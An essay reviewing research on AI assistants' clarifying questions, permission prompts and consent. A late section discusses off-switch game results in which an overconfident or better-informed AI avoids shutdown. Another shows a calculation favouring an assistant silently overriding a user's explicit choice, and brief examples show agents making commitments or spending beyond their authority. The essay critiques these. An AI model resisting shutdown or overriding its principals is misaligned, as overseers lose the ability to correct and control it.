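In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) tested how much the timing of an interruption matters. They first had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and note where one step ended and the next began. They predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be the breaks most viewers agreed on, and that the worst would be in the middle of a step. Sixteen students then edited documents, summarised short films and searched for academic papers. In most trials, a full-screen window interrupted them with the opening of a news story, and they had to pick a headline for it. In the editing task, the predicted best moment was just after a correction, and the predicted worst was while the student was typing one.

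Annoyance was 56 percent higher and frustration 49 percent higher when interruptions came at the worst moments rather than the best. The students rated the program as 43 percent more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the best moments. Their annoyance after a well-timed interruption did not differ significantly from their annoyance with no interruption, although a study of sixteen people could easily miss a moderate difference. Timing had no measurable effect on how long the tasks took.

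Time is a poor measure of the burden of a question. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people, most of them German university students, played a personnel manager answering three batches of twelve emails. During two of the batches, a "supervisor" telephoned or messaged them every two minutes with questions. In one batch the questions were about personnel, such as how many employees were in that day, and in the other they were about unrelated matters, such as how many hot dogs to buy for 240 people.

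Participants finished a batch of emails in about 20.5 minutes when interrupted, not counting the interruptions, and in 22.8 minutes when uninterrupted. They made no more errors when interrupted and were just as polite, though their emails were a little shorter. But their stress rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and their frustration from 4.7 to about 6.5. Mark and colleagues suggest that people work faster to make up for the time they expect to lose. Questions about personnel, the subject of the work, were about as stressful as unrelated questions about hot dogs, so a question can cause stress even when it concerns what the user is working on.

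In *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), Marsh and co-authors contradict those findings on both time and stress, reporting longer task times and no effect on stress. Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz found that interruptions can also harm memory. People were more likely to forget what they were looking for when instant messages arrived early in a search task than when the messages arrived late.

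These experiments resemble some uses of an assistant more than others. Participants in the first two were busy with their own work, had to respond at once and gained nothing by answering. Someone who has just asked for dinner is waiting for a reply, so an immediate question doesn't interrupt them, and answering it gets them a better dinner. The experiments are more like a case where an agent works in the background for half an hour and then sends a question while the user is writing a report. Even then, the user can protect their attention by leaving the message unread, although the agent has to wait for the answer.

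### How people respond to clarifying questions

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on search systems, which suggests that good clarifying questions led people to explore a subject in more depth and search more successfully, while poor ones hindered them. It also cites a recent study in which questions raised people's trust and confidence in a conversational system but took more mental effort.

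Their own experiment tested what happens after the question. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as buying earbuds, renting a flat or arranging a group dinner in Chicago. Half received the assistant's recommendation at once, while the other half first answered two questions, each offering two options with an advantage and a drawback. Each recommendation had three paragraphs, and two of the three each person saw broke a requirement stated in the task. For example, someone who chose to install a smart lock themselves might get a plan to do so with a lock that would arrive a week after the deadline.

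People rated the questions close to 8 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17 percent agreed that answering them had been extra effort. On seven-point scales, they gave the assistant 5.4 for understanding what mattered to them and 5.3 for satisfaction, while people who had answered no questions gave it 4.9 on both. They also asked for a different option on grounds of taste after 11 percent of recommendations, compared with 19 percent in the group that answered no questions, so the questions replaced some corrections.

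But they checked less. They spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a recommendation, compared with 81 seconds in the other group, and accepted more recommendations without changes:

| Recommendation | Accepted unchanged, no questions | Accepted unchanged, after two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Met every requirement | 61% | 76% |
| Broke one requirement | 39% | 52% |

The questions made people more willing to accept both good and bad recommendations. They did not make people worse at telling the two apart, since the gap between the rows is about the same in both columns (22 and 24 percentage points). Some of the added willingness was justified, because the recommendations now fitted people's tastes. It was least justified where the assistant had asked a question, since people accepted 60 percent of the recommendations with a mistake in a part they had answered a question about, and 43 percent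 of those with a mistake elsewhere.

Zheng and colleagues could not tell whether this came from the exchange itself or from participants seeing their own choice reflected in the text. Participants also didn't have to live with the flat or the lock, and people may check more carefully when they do. Still, the result applies directly to the team dinner, where a user who has just told the assistant that the team likes Thai food may check less carefully whether the Thai menu stays within the budget.

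### Approving without reading

Agents that can change files or spend money also ask for permission, often before every action. One permission prompt takes only a click to answer, but hundreds of them become a burden.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents causing problems with files, and finds that the user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on a mode that approves everything, since the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't show how often automatic approval is harmless.

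People who do answer the prompts may stop reading them. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts, growing less careful over time and sometimes skipping review when in a hurry. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern among people who review code written by AI agents. Over time they approved more of it and wrote 28 percent fewer comments, and the reviewers whose approval rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. This is weaker evidence of habit than the paper claims, because someone with good reason to trust an agent also has good reason to inspect its work less. The paper argues that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agent would have kept inspecting as closely as before, though it concedes that some of the decline may be rational.

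An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) did not find that fewer prompts made people more careful, although greater care would be expected if prompts tire people out. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information.

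Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time once the time spent writing them is counted. They also blocked 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than approval of every action did. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules. Yan compared designs that differed in several ways, so the experiment can't establish why the group with fewer prompts let more through. It does show that an "ask" rule protects people only as well as they judge each request.

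Careless approvals also make an assistant's later guesses less reliable. Suppose a user has approved twenty orders that were slightly over budget. The assistant might conclude that the user doesn't mind going over, when they actually stopped reading after the third order. An assistant that infers preferences from approvals should give more weight to an order the user changed than to one they simply approved.

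According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of research proposals and commercial products, users of commercial agents often have to choose between a stream of prompts and an automatic reviewer over which they have little control. One way developers have found around this is a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can act freely because its actions affect nothing outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut the prompts in its programming agent, Claude Code, by 84 percent, though it works only if someone has drawn the boundary correctly. Another way is to have the user approve a plan once instead of each step.

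### How often coding agents ask and users interrupt

Most of the evidence from everyday use comes from programming agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed hundreds of thousands of Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as it did on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This suggests that Claude Code has some ability to recognise its own uncertainty, but doesn't show whether it asked at the right moments or about the right things.

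In a sample of these stops, Claude Code offered a choice between approaches 35 percent of the time. It asked for diagnostic information or test results in 21 percent, clarification of a vague or incomplete request in 13 percent, a password or other access in 12 percent, and approval in 11 percent. Guessing the user's preferences therefore could not have answered a large share of its questions. Users interrupted most often to add missing technical context or correct something (32 percent), and only 5 percent of interruptions came from users changing their requirements. A Claude model classified the reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

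Users supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Yet the experienced users interrupted more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn runs from the user's message to the point where the agent stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may work well in programming, where a user can run the code and undo a change, but it would not help much with actions that can't be undone, such as ordering a dinner that the restaurant has since cooked.

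Independent data are less flattering. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3 percent of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2 percent. Users followed roughly 46 percent of prompts with a correction, a rejection or a report that something didn't work.

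The two sources disagree about whether the agent asks more often than users interrupt. They cover different users and different months, and they may count questions differently. Baumann and colleagues apparently counted uses of a special tool for asking, which would miss questions the agent wrote at the end of a reply. Their programmers were early adopters of a logging tool, and sessions that users abandoned may be missing from the dataset. The 46 percent also does not measure how many questions the agent should have asked, since many of the complaints were about faulty code that no answer from the user would have prevented.

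In these logs, users interrupted the agent unusually often just as it moved from planning to carrying out the plan. That step made up 0.1 percent of the agent's actions but 14.7 percent of the last actions before an interruption. Users seem to read the plan, notice what is wrong with it and stop the agent before it changes anything. A written plan lets them check many stated assumptions at once, while correcting them is still easy.

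A question delays the work longer when the user has stepped away. Baumann and colleagues found that half of Claude Code's turns lasted about 20 seconds or less and 90 percent ended within a minute and a half, so the user is usually still nearby. But one turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. If an agent stops to ask a question ten minutes into such a task while the user is at lunch, most of the work will still be left to do when the user returns.

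### How the form of a question changes its burden

Combining questions can reduce the burden, though not always. Let s be the burden of turning to the assistant and back again, and r the burden of reading and answering one question. Suppose the assistant has two questions, and there is a probability q that the second will still be worth asking after the first answer. Asking both together imposes a burden of s + 2r. Asking one at a time imposes s + r for the first question and an average of q(s + r) for the second. Asking together is therefore better when

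r(1 − q) < qs

In the sushi dinner example, the assistant needs to know whether everyone eats fish and, only if they do, whether it may go over the budget. If the chance that everyone eats fish is one half, it should ask both questions together when the user would find turning to the assistant more of a burden than answering one question. That is probably the case for a user who has gone back to other work. A user who is still looking at the screen can turn to the assistant with almost no effort, so it makes sense to ask about fish first and about the budget only if everyone eats fish.

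Multiple-choice questions are quick to answer, as the low effort ratings in Zheng and colleagues' experiment suggest, but they limit the answer to what the assistant has thought of. A user asked "Thai or pizza?" may choose Thai without mentioning that the meeting falls during Ramadan and half the team will not eat until sunset. An open question such as "Is there anything I should know about the group?" could bring that out, but it takes more thought and typing to answer. The assistant can offer both by listing two or three options and leaving room for another answer.

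A default can save the user from having to reply. For example, the assistant might write that it will order the Thai menu at three o'clock unless it hears otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises that a request for approval should make clear what will happen if the user doesn't respond, and that the agent should pause in that case. Pausing is right for an action that needs permission, but excessive for the choice of cuisine, where it could leave ten people without dinner. A good default would do no serious harm if the user never saw the message. Here, that means Thai food, no nuts, and a total within the usual budget, since silence doesn't show that the user agrees to spend more.

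Stating an assumption demands even less of the user, but it helps only if the user reads it. The evidence on permission prompts suggests that users would soon stop reading a list of fifteen assumptions under every reply, just as they stop reading repeated prompts, so the assistant should state only the few that would matter most if they were wrong. Zheng and colleagues propose that an assistant show which requirements it has checked and which conclusions rest on an assumption. They warn against simply marking a subject as covered, because that could make people even less inclined to look at it.

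### Questions people can't answer yet

A user may not have an answer to a clarifying question. Someone who asks for "something a bit special", for example, may not know what they mean by it. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) studies such descriptions, which it calls soft because several interpretations are equally defensible. An essay can be original in its ideas, style or structure, and someone who asks for the most original essays may only discover which of these they care about after seeing some ranked. Defining originality beforehand would take them effort, and they might later abandon the definition.

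Their system, AttriFy, estimates how soft a description is and asks for clarification if it seems soft enough. It then turns the description into a measure, applies that measure to the texts and lets the user accept, reject or change the result. For the dinner, an AI could similarly show three complete menus with prices instead of asking what "special" means.

Showing examples also influences what people choose. Holter and colleagues note that too much guidance can steer people towards particular aspects and leave others unexplored. If all three menus are Asian, the user will probably choose an Asian one and may come to believe that this is what they wanted. The wording of a question can have a similar effect. "Shall I get the usual pizza, or do you want to spend more on Thai?" may get a different answer from "Pizza is quicker and Thai has more for the vegetarians. Which would you like?"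 Zheng and colleagues gave every option in their experiment both a benefit and a drawback, which at least makes the trade-off visible. When the user has no settled preference, no wording is completely neutral, as Slovic's gambles showed. An assistant that gets a quick answer to such a question should treat it as tentative and be ready for the user to change their mind when they see the basket.

### When in a task an answer is still useful

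An answer can lose its value while the agent works. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, give the example of an agent that takes thirty actions to build a quarterly report before finding out that the user meant fiscal quarters and not calendar quarters. They express the idea as a limit on the value of information V when it arrives at time t:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

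C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. If 60 percent did, the answer can be worth at most 40 percent of its value at the start, and it may be worth less because undoing work takes effort.

To measure this, researchers removed a piece of the instructions from each of 84 tasks in three existing benchmarks. The missing piece was the goal (what to deliver), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule to follow) or context. The agent received it after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the number of actions it normally needed with full instructions. For comparison, the agent also did each task with full instructions, and again without ever receiving the missing piece. The experiment tested four models, one of them on only one benchmark, in more than 6,000 runs. Because the agent received the information whether or not it asked, the experiment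 could measure the value of an answer separately from the agent's skill at asking.

The two benchmarks with the clearest results were MCP-Atlas, which consists of short tasks with software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real programs. The figures give the proportion of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Missing piece | Full instructions | Supplied at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
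|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

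On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal after a tenth of the work did almost as well as those that had it from the start, but learning it after 70 percent no longer helped. In one task, the user asked for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet but didn't name the format. Agents that learned early that the user wanted CSV, a simple table format, produced it straight away. When they learned this halfway through, two of the three models had to discard several actions, and by 90 percent all three had already finished the job in the wrong format.

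Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs keeps its value longer, until about halfway through the task, because agents can partly make up for its absence by exploring. For example, an agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can search the database for it. This explanation is plausible, but the figures support it only weakly. On MCP-Atlas, most of the benefit of knowing the input had also disappeared by 30 percent of the way through, when the advantage over never knowing it had fallen from 13 percentage points to 3, or about one of the 28 combinations of task and model.

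There are larger exceptions. According to the paper's summary, an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer, but on SWE-Bench Pro every kind of information in the table still helped when it arrived 90 percent of the way through the task. A program may be easier to correct late than a short chain of tool calls. On the third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, agents failed so often even with full instructions that the timing of the goal had no visible effect. Constraints made no difference on MCP-Atlas, where agents with full instructions did no better than agents without them. Each figure for SWE-Bench Pro comes from only 12 to 31 combinations, which is probably why some agents did better with a late message than with complete instructions.

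The safest conclusion is that an early answer is usually at least as good as a late one and sometimes far better. The amount of wasted work supports this. On TheAgentCompany, of the actions taken before the answer arrived, the share that an agent with full instructions would not have taken rose from zero when the answer came 10 percent of the way through the task to 21.7 percent when it came 90 percent of the way through. Some of those actions were useful exploration, so this share is an upper limit on the waste.

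Gulati and colleagues ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany tasks that were missing information. They gave the models a tool for asking the user and let them decide when to ask. The models asked late or not at all, although they had been told that critical information might be missing and that they should ask for it.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question | Successful sessions |
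|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | not reported |

Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier. Every task lacked something, so asking in about half of them doesn't look excessive, although some of the gaps were harmless and the model sometimes asked up to five times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked only one question whenever it asked, and it succeeded more often, but the two models differ in too many other ways for this to show that one question is better than several. All three models now have successors. It is also unclear how much it mattered that the models asked late, because these sessions used the same benchmark on which early information about the goal had made no difference.

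### What to ask at the start and what to leave for later

The evidence on timing and on interruptions favours asking about the goal before the work begins. No work has been wasted yet, and the user has just sent the request and is probably still at the keyboard. An agent that expects to work for an hour has particular reason to ask all its important questions together at the start, because the user may soon leave.

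The agent shouldn't ask about anything it can look up without prying. For the team dinner, it can check last month's order, the usual budget and which restaurants deliver on Friday. It should also hold back questions that the search may make unnecessary, such as who eats fish, which won't matter if no sushi restaurant delivers. But if it waits too long, it will already have based other work on a guess, so it should ask just before the first action that depends on the answer and would be hard to undo.

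The assistant should first send the questions that other people will take a long time to answer. On Tuesday, it can ask the ten colleagues what food they can't eat, then compare restaurants while the replies come in. Before it pays, it can show the user one basket with the two or three assumptions that matter most. By then the user has answered a question or two and is likely to review the basket less carefully, so the assistant should check every dish against the replies before showing it.

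## Decisions that a good guess does not settle

Suppose the Thai menu that best suits the team costs $340, and the usual budget for a team dinner is $300. The user has approved small overruns before, and the assistant is right to be 97 percent sure that they would approve this one. It still doesn't have permission to spend the extra $40, because permission comes from the user's agreement, and the assistant has only predicted that the user would agree.

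### Predicting agreement and having it

If a neighbour borrows your bicycle without asking, the fact that you would have lent it is probably a good excuse, but you can still tell them to ask next time. Ronald Dworkin similarly argued in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. What people would have agreed to may help show that an arrangement is fair, but it doesn't bind them as a promise does.

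Predicting a yes would still differ from getting one even if the assistant were more accurate. The user might refuse the $40 because of a conversation with the finance office that morning, or for no good reason. An assistant that acts on a predicted yes takes away the user's chance to say no, even in the 97 cases in a hundred where they would have said yes. Somebody also has to answer for the money, which is easier for a user who approved the overrun than for one who discovers it on the receipt and has to defend a decision they never made.

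T. M. Scanlon, in *The Significance of Choice* (1988), separates three reasons for wanting to choose. The first is that choosing usually gets people something they like better, and a good enough guess could do that for them. Even an accurate guess does not help with the other two. The second is that a choice can express something about the person who makes it. Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, because part of its meaning is that he chose it. The third is that denying someone a choice that adults normally make can imply that they are not competent to make it.

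Predicted agreement still matters, and David Enoch explains why in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017). He distinguishes sovereignty, which is having the final say, from non-alienation, which is living in line with one's own deep commitments. An assistant that remembers a user's ethical objection to meat and orders a meatless meal respects that commitment without having to ask. Spending the user's money is a matter of sovereignty, so predicted agreement is a much weaker reason to go ahead without asking.

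### Which decisions belong to the user

Spending money is the clearest case. The user could have spent it on something else, and the assistant seldom knows all the alternatives. The money may also belong to an employer, in which case the user has only limited authority to approve spending it.

A message in the user's name creates a further problem, because the recipient will treat it as the user's word. Voloshin (2026), in *Stop treating AI agents like mind readers*, imagines a small jewellery maker who asks an agent to "increase visibility". The agent negotiates with large retailers and commits the business to supplying more than it can produce. Voloshin runs a firm that sells AI integration, but the hypothetical case shows how an action can serve the stated goal and still make a promise that only the owner was entitled to make.

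Deletion is hard to undo, and it limits what the user can look up or prove later. An assistant that deletes old receipts to free up space may be right that nobody has opened them for years, but the user may have kept them in case someone eventually asks for them.

An assistant can reveal private facts during ordinary tasks. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) reports an example from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. A user who has mentioned her pregnancy in another conversation asks ChatGPT to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. The message must not reveal the pregnancy. An assistant might correctly predict that she will tell them within a month, but when and how they hear is up to her. If the private fact is a colleague's nut allergy, the user's permission may not be enough, because the colleague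 should decide whether to share it.

Other choices express who someone is. If Friday's dinner is a farewell party, an assistant with years of the user's emails might write almost the same leaving card the user would have. Many users would welcome a draft. But if the assistant signs and sends the card by itself, the colleague receives an accurate prediction of the user's good wishes instead of a message from the user.

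Not every payment or message needs the user's approval. Telling the restaurant that ten people are coming only carries out a decision the user has already made. The hard part is judging how far that decision extends.

### Delegating in order not to be asked

People often hand over a task because they don't want to make the decisions it involves. An assistant would fail them if it asked them to approve every decision, or if it did only what the request literally says.

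Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, make the best case for inference. They analysed 100 of the coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues had collected. In 56 percent of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary, and an agent could have inferred 52 percent of the useful later additions from the project. In their main example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The shop's logs show that most timed-out payments have gone through, so an agent that follows the instruction literally will charge customers twice.

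Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks in which the user didn't know some of the requirements, so asking would not have revealed them, but the agent could discover them all. Eight leading models succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often with the partial instruction than with a complete one. Models scored 16 to 34 points higher when prompted to treat the instruction as evidence than when they carried it out literally. However, a language model played the user, and in real projects the files may not contain the answer.

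The payment example concerns what the job requires, not what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that prevents double charges stays within its task. If it also finds and refunds last month's double charges, the owner would very likely approve, and may be legally obliged to pay, but the agent has spent the company's money without being authorized to make that decision.

A user who delegates a task also gives the AI some permission, and the AI has to infer how much. "Sort out Friday's dinner" must include permission to spend the usual amount. Anything else it includes depends on what the user meant by the request, which is narrower than what they would accept if asked. For example, they would probably agree to spend $340, but nothing they said covers that amount.

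A user who tires of being asked can give a standing permission, for example to spend up to $350 on any team dinner. Products have begun to offer this. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents whose users define what each may do on its own, with custom rules and a separate check before the agent acts.

Standing permissions depend on conditions that the user may not have stated. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports an example from the Model Spec in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details on a bill have changed. The user allowed automatic payment assuming that the money would go to known suppliers, and new details may mean fraud. This case is easy because practically everyone would want the agent to ask. It is harder to guess whether a user would want to be asked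 when a supplier raises its price by 4 percent, and a user who sets a limit in advance spares the agent from guessing.

Habits don't amount to standing permission. According to KIberblick, OpenAI's models should not store a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says so. Repeated approvals are even weaker evidence if the user clicked through them without reading. The assistant can instead use the habit to propose a rule: "You approved the last six small overruns. Should I go up to $350 without asking from now on?" If the user agrees, the assistant has permission for every later dinner up to that amount and no longer has to rely on a prediction.

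Occasionally the assistant lacks permission and can't get it, such as when the restaurant cancels an hour before the meal while the user is on a plane. Ordering elsewhere for $310 seems defensible, because the user can't answer, waiting would leave ten people without dinner, and the assistant goes only slightly beyond what the user authorised.

### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

Doctors also have to act on unstated preferences, with much more at stake. When a patient can't make decisions, they commonly turn to a surrogate, usually a relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies in which surrogates tried to predict patients' stated wishes for hypothetical situations. The surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient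 did no better, and neither did those who had discussed treatment with the patient beforehand.

*Advance Directives as Acts of Communication* (Ditto and colleagues, 2001) reports a randomised trial with 401 older outpatients and their surrogates. Surrogates predicted patients' wishes no more accurately when the patients had completed written instructions, even if the pair had also discussed them. Projection may be part of the reason, since Fagerlin and colleagues (2001) found that surrogates' predictions tended to resemble what the surrogates would want for themselves.

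If relatives predict this badly, a statistical model might do as well or better. In 2014, Rid and Wendler proposed the patient preference predictor, which would estimate a patient's wishes from those of similar people. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp and colleagues (2024) proposed making one for each patient by fine-tuning a language model on the patient's writing, such as emails and social media posts, and, where available, on records of earlier treatment decisions. They argue that it could be more accurate than relatives and closer to the patient's own values.

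No one yet knows whether it would be more accurate. The digital twins described earlier had hundreds of a person's answers and still did poorly at distinguishing that person from others on new subjects, and few people write much about ventilators in their emails. Accuracy is also hard to test. Researchers can compare a prediction with what healthy people say about an imagined illness, but those people might answer differently once they were ill.

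Other critics would object even to an accurate predictor. Nathaniel Sharadin (2018) compares group-based predictors to a legal puzzle in which many people think it wrong to hold someone liable merely because most people in the same position were guilty. Building the model from the patient's own words resolves some of that worry. But Jakob Mainz points out that patients can have preferences about the method as well as the treatment, and that objection still applies. Someone might want doctors to withdraw life support in a certain condition but not want them to learn this from an algorithm.

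Evidence suggests that patients care who decides. Puchalski and colleagues (2000) asked two groups of hospital patients, one very old and one seriously ill, whether, if they could no longer decide about resuscitation, they would want their own stated preference followed or the decision left to their family and doctor. In the first group, 71 percent chose the family and doctor, as did 78 percent of the second. Relatives chosen this way hold something like a standing permission to decide, which does not depend on how accurately they predict the patient's wishes. A more accurate model could advise them but would not be entitled to replace them.

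The medical case for predicting a patient's preferences also depends on her being unable to state them. Once she wakes up and can think clearly, doctors ask her, however well the predictor has performed. When an assistant's user is away, it is usually only for a short time, and she can answer when she returns.

### Deference that comes from uncertainty

Some computer scientists have tried to derive deference from a machine's uncertainty, without appealing to rights. Their model is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan set out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The machine has to learn this from what the person does.

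In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), the same four researchers asked when such a machine would let a person switch it off. Let U be the value to the person of an action the machine is considering, with 0 for doing nothing. The machine can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Consulting the person then improves the expected result by

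E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The first term is the average result when the person blocks every bad action. The second is the best the machine can do alone. The difference is the value of the information the machine gets from the person's decision.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting alone has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Consulting has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is 5 higher, because the person stops the action in the bad cases. The table repeats the calculation for a machine that assigns a higher probability to the action being good. Its last column drops the assumption that the person is always right. It gives the rate of mistakes, whether stopping good actions or allowing bad ones, above which the machine would do better to act alone.

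| Probability that the action is good | Act alone | Consult | Gain | Act alone if the person errs more often than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 9.4 | 9.9 | 0.5 | 4.8% |
| 0.999 | 9.94 | 9.99 | 0.05 | 0.5% |

At 0.9, the machine should listen even to somebody who is wrong a third of the time, but at 0.999 it should ignore anyone who makes more than about one mistake in 200 decisions, which includes nearly everyone.

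These probabilities are the machine's own estimates, and they can be wrong. Suppose it estimates a 0.999 chance of a good result when the true chance is 0.9, and consulting the person takes 1 point of their time. It calculates that consulting would lose 0.95 points, so it acts without asking. Acting averages 4 points, while consulting would have averaged 8. The machine consults only when it calculates that the person might change its decision, so overconfidence can stop it from consulting when it should.

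Ryan Carey developed this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), which gives examples where a programmer's error in the machine's model of human values removes its reason to obey a shutdown command. Carey recommends looking for designs that obey under weaker assumptions, for example as long as one small, verified part of the system works. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2024) shows that even when the person is perfectly rational and the machine wants the same thing, the machine may do best to avoid shutdown if it has information the person lacks.

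### When obedience gives worse results

*Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, 2017) argues the other side. People give orders that don't match their own preferences, and a perfectly obedient robot repeats all of these mistakes. The paper proves that a robot can do better for such a person by inferring what they want from all their orders so far than by simply carrying out the latest one.

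After years of team dinners, an assistant may be 99 percent sure that the team wants Thai. This month the user selects pizza, but when choosing between two menus the user clicks the wrong one a tenth of the time. The probability that the team wants Thai and the user misclicks is 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099, and the probability that the team wants pizza and the user selects it is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. The selection is therefore about 92 percent likely to be a mistake, and an assistant that maximises the expected result will order Thai without asking. With the earlier figures, where a wrong menu loses 8 points and a question loses 1, asking would prevent an average loss of only 0.67 points, which is less than the point it loses.

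Most users would be angry to get Thai after selecting pizza. One reason is that the assistant may be wrong. The team may have changed since the spring, so the 99 percent figure may be out of date. Milli and colleagues tested errors of this kind and found that a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about can do worse than an obedient one. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient, which is the safer mistake. They also studied how a robot might begin to detect that its model is wrong, and concluded that robots should err on the side of obedience.

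Even if the assistant were right, the user would still have the other reason to be angry. Milli and colleagues judge a robot by the value it obtains for its owner, and by that measure overruling a slip is purely a gain. But the user had the right to make the choice, even a wrong one. Asking "You picked pizza this time, is that right?" lets them correct a slip and still make the decision themselves. The calculation scores asking below silence, which shows that it leaves something out.

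### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

In an earlier version of its Model Spec, published in October 2025, OpenAI asked the assistant to consider which actions were sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. In March 2026, OpenAI added in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that agents should fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

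The Model Spec version of 29 October 2026 says more about the difference between a prediction and a decision. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need judgment for situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage that limits this judgment. GPT may point out what a user could come to regret, such as an angry email, but it should not treat its forecast of the user's eventual choice "as a decision the user has already made". It should also check with the user when it expects they might not endorse a request on reflection.

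According to KIberblick's summary, GPT should state its assumption or ask when a matter is unclear or sensitive, or when an action is costly. It should also distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. An inferred preference may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank, so the user who selected pizza should get pizza even if GPT inferred a different preference.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 similarly says that Claude should read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, look for underlying goals and unstated standards, and respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. Because waiting for a person during a long task can waste a lot of time, it says Claude should look for ways to ask questions while it keeps working, or make its choices visible and easy to reverse. Stopping for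 confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action.

Anthropic's document also says that if another AI agent passes on an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat it only as a report that somebody approved. Claude should also avoid high-stakes actions that the people it works for have forbidden or would forbid if asked, so a predicted refusal is enough to stop an action. Neither company treats predicted agreement as enough to authorise one. This asymmetry makes sense because an AI that wrongly predicts a refusal can usually correct the mistake by asking.

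Mowshowitz describes the Spec as principles and rules of action, while the constitution emphasizes character and virtue. In October, OpenAI slightly loosened the Spec's rules on irreversible actions by making the control of side effects a principle that users can explicitly override. It also made the Spec stricter by requiring GPT to treat side effects as real unless told otherwise, even in what looks like a test.

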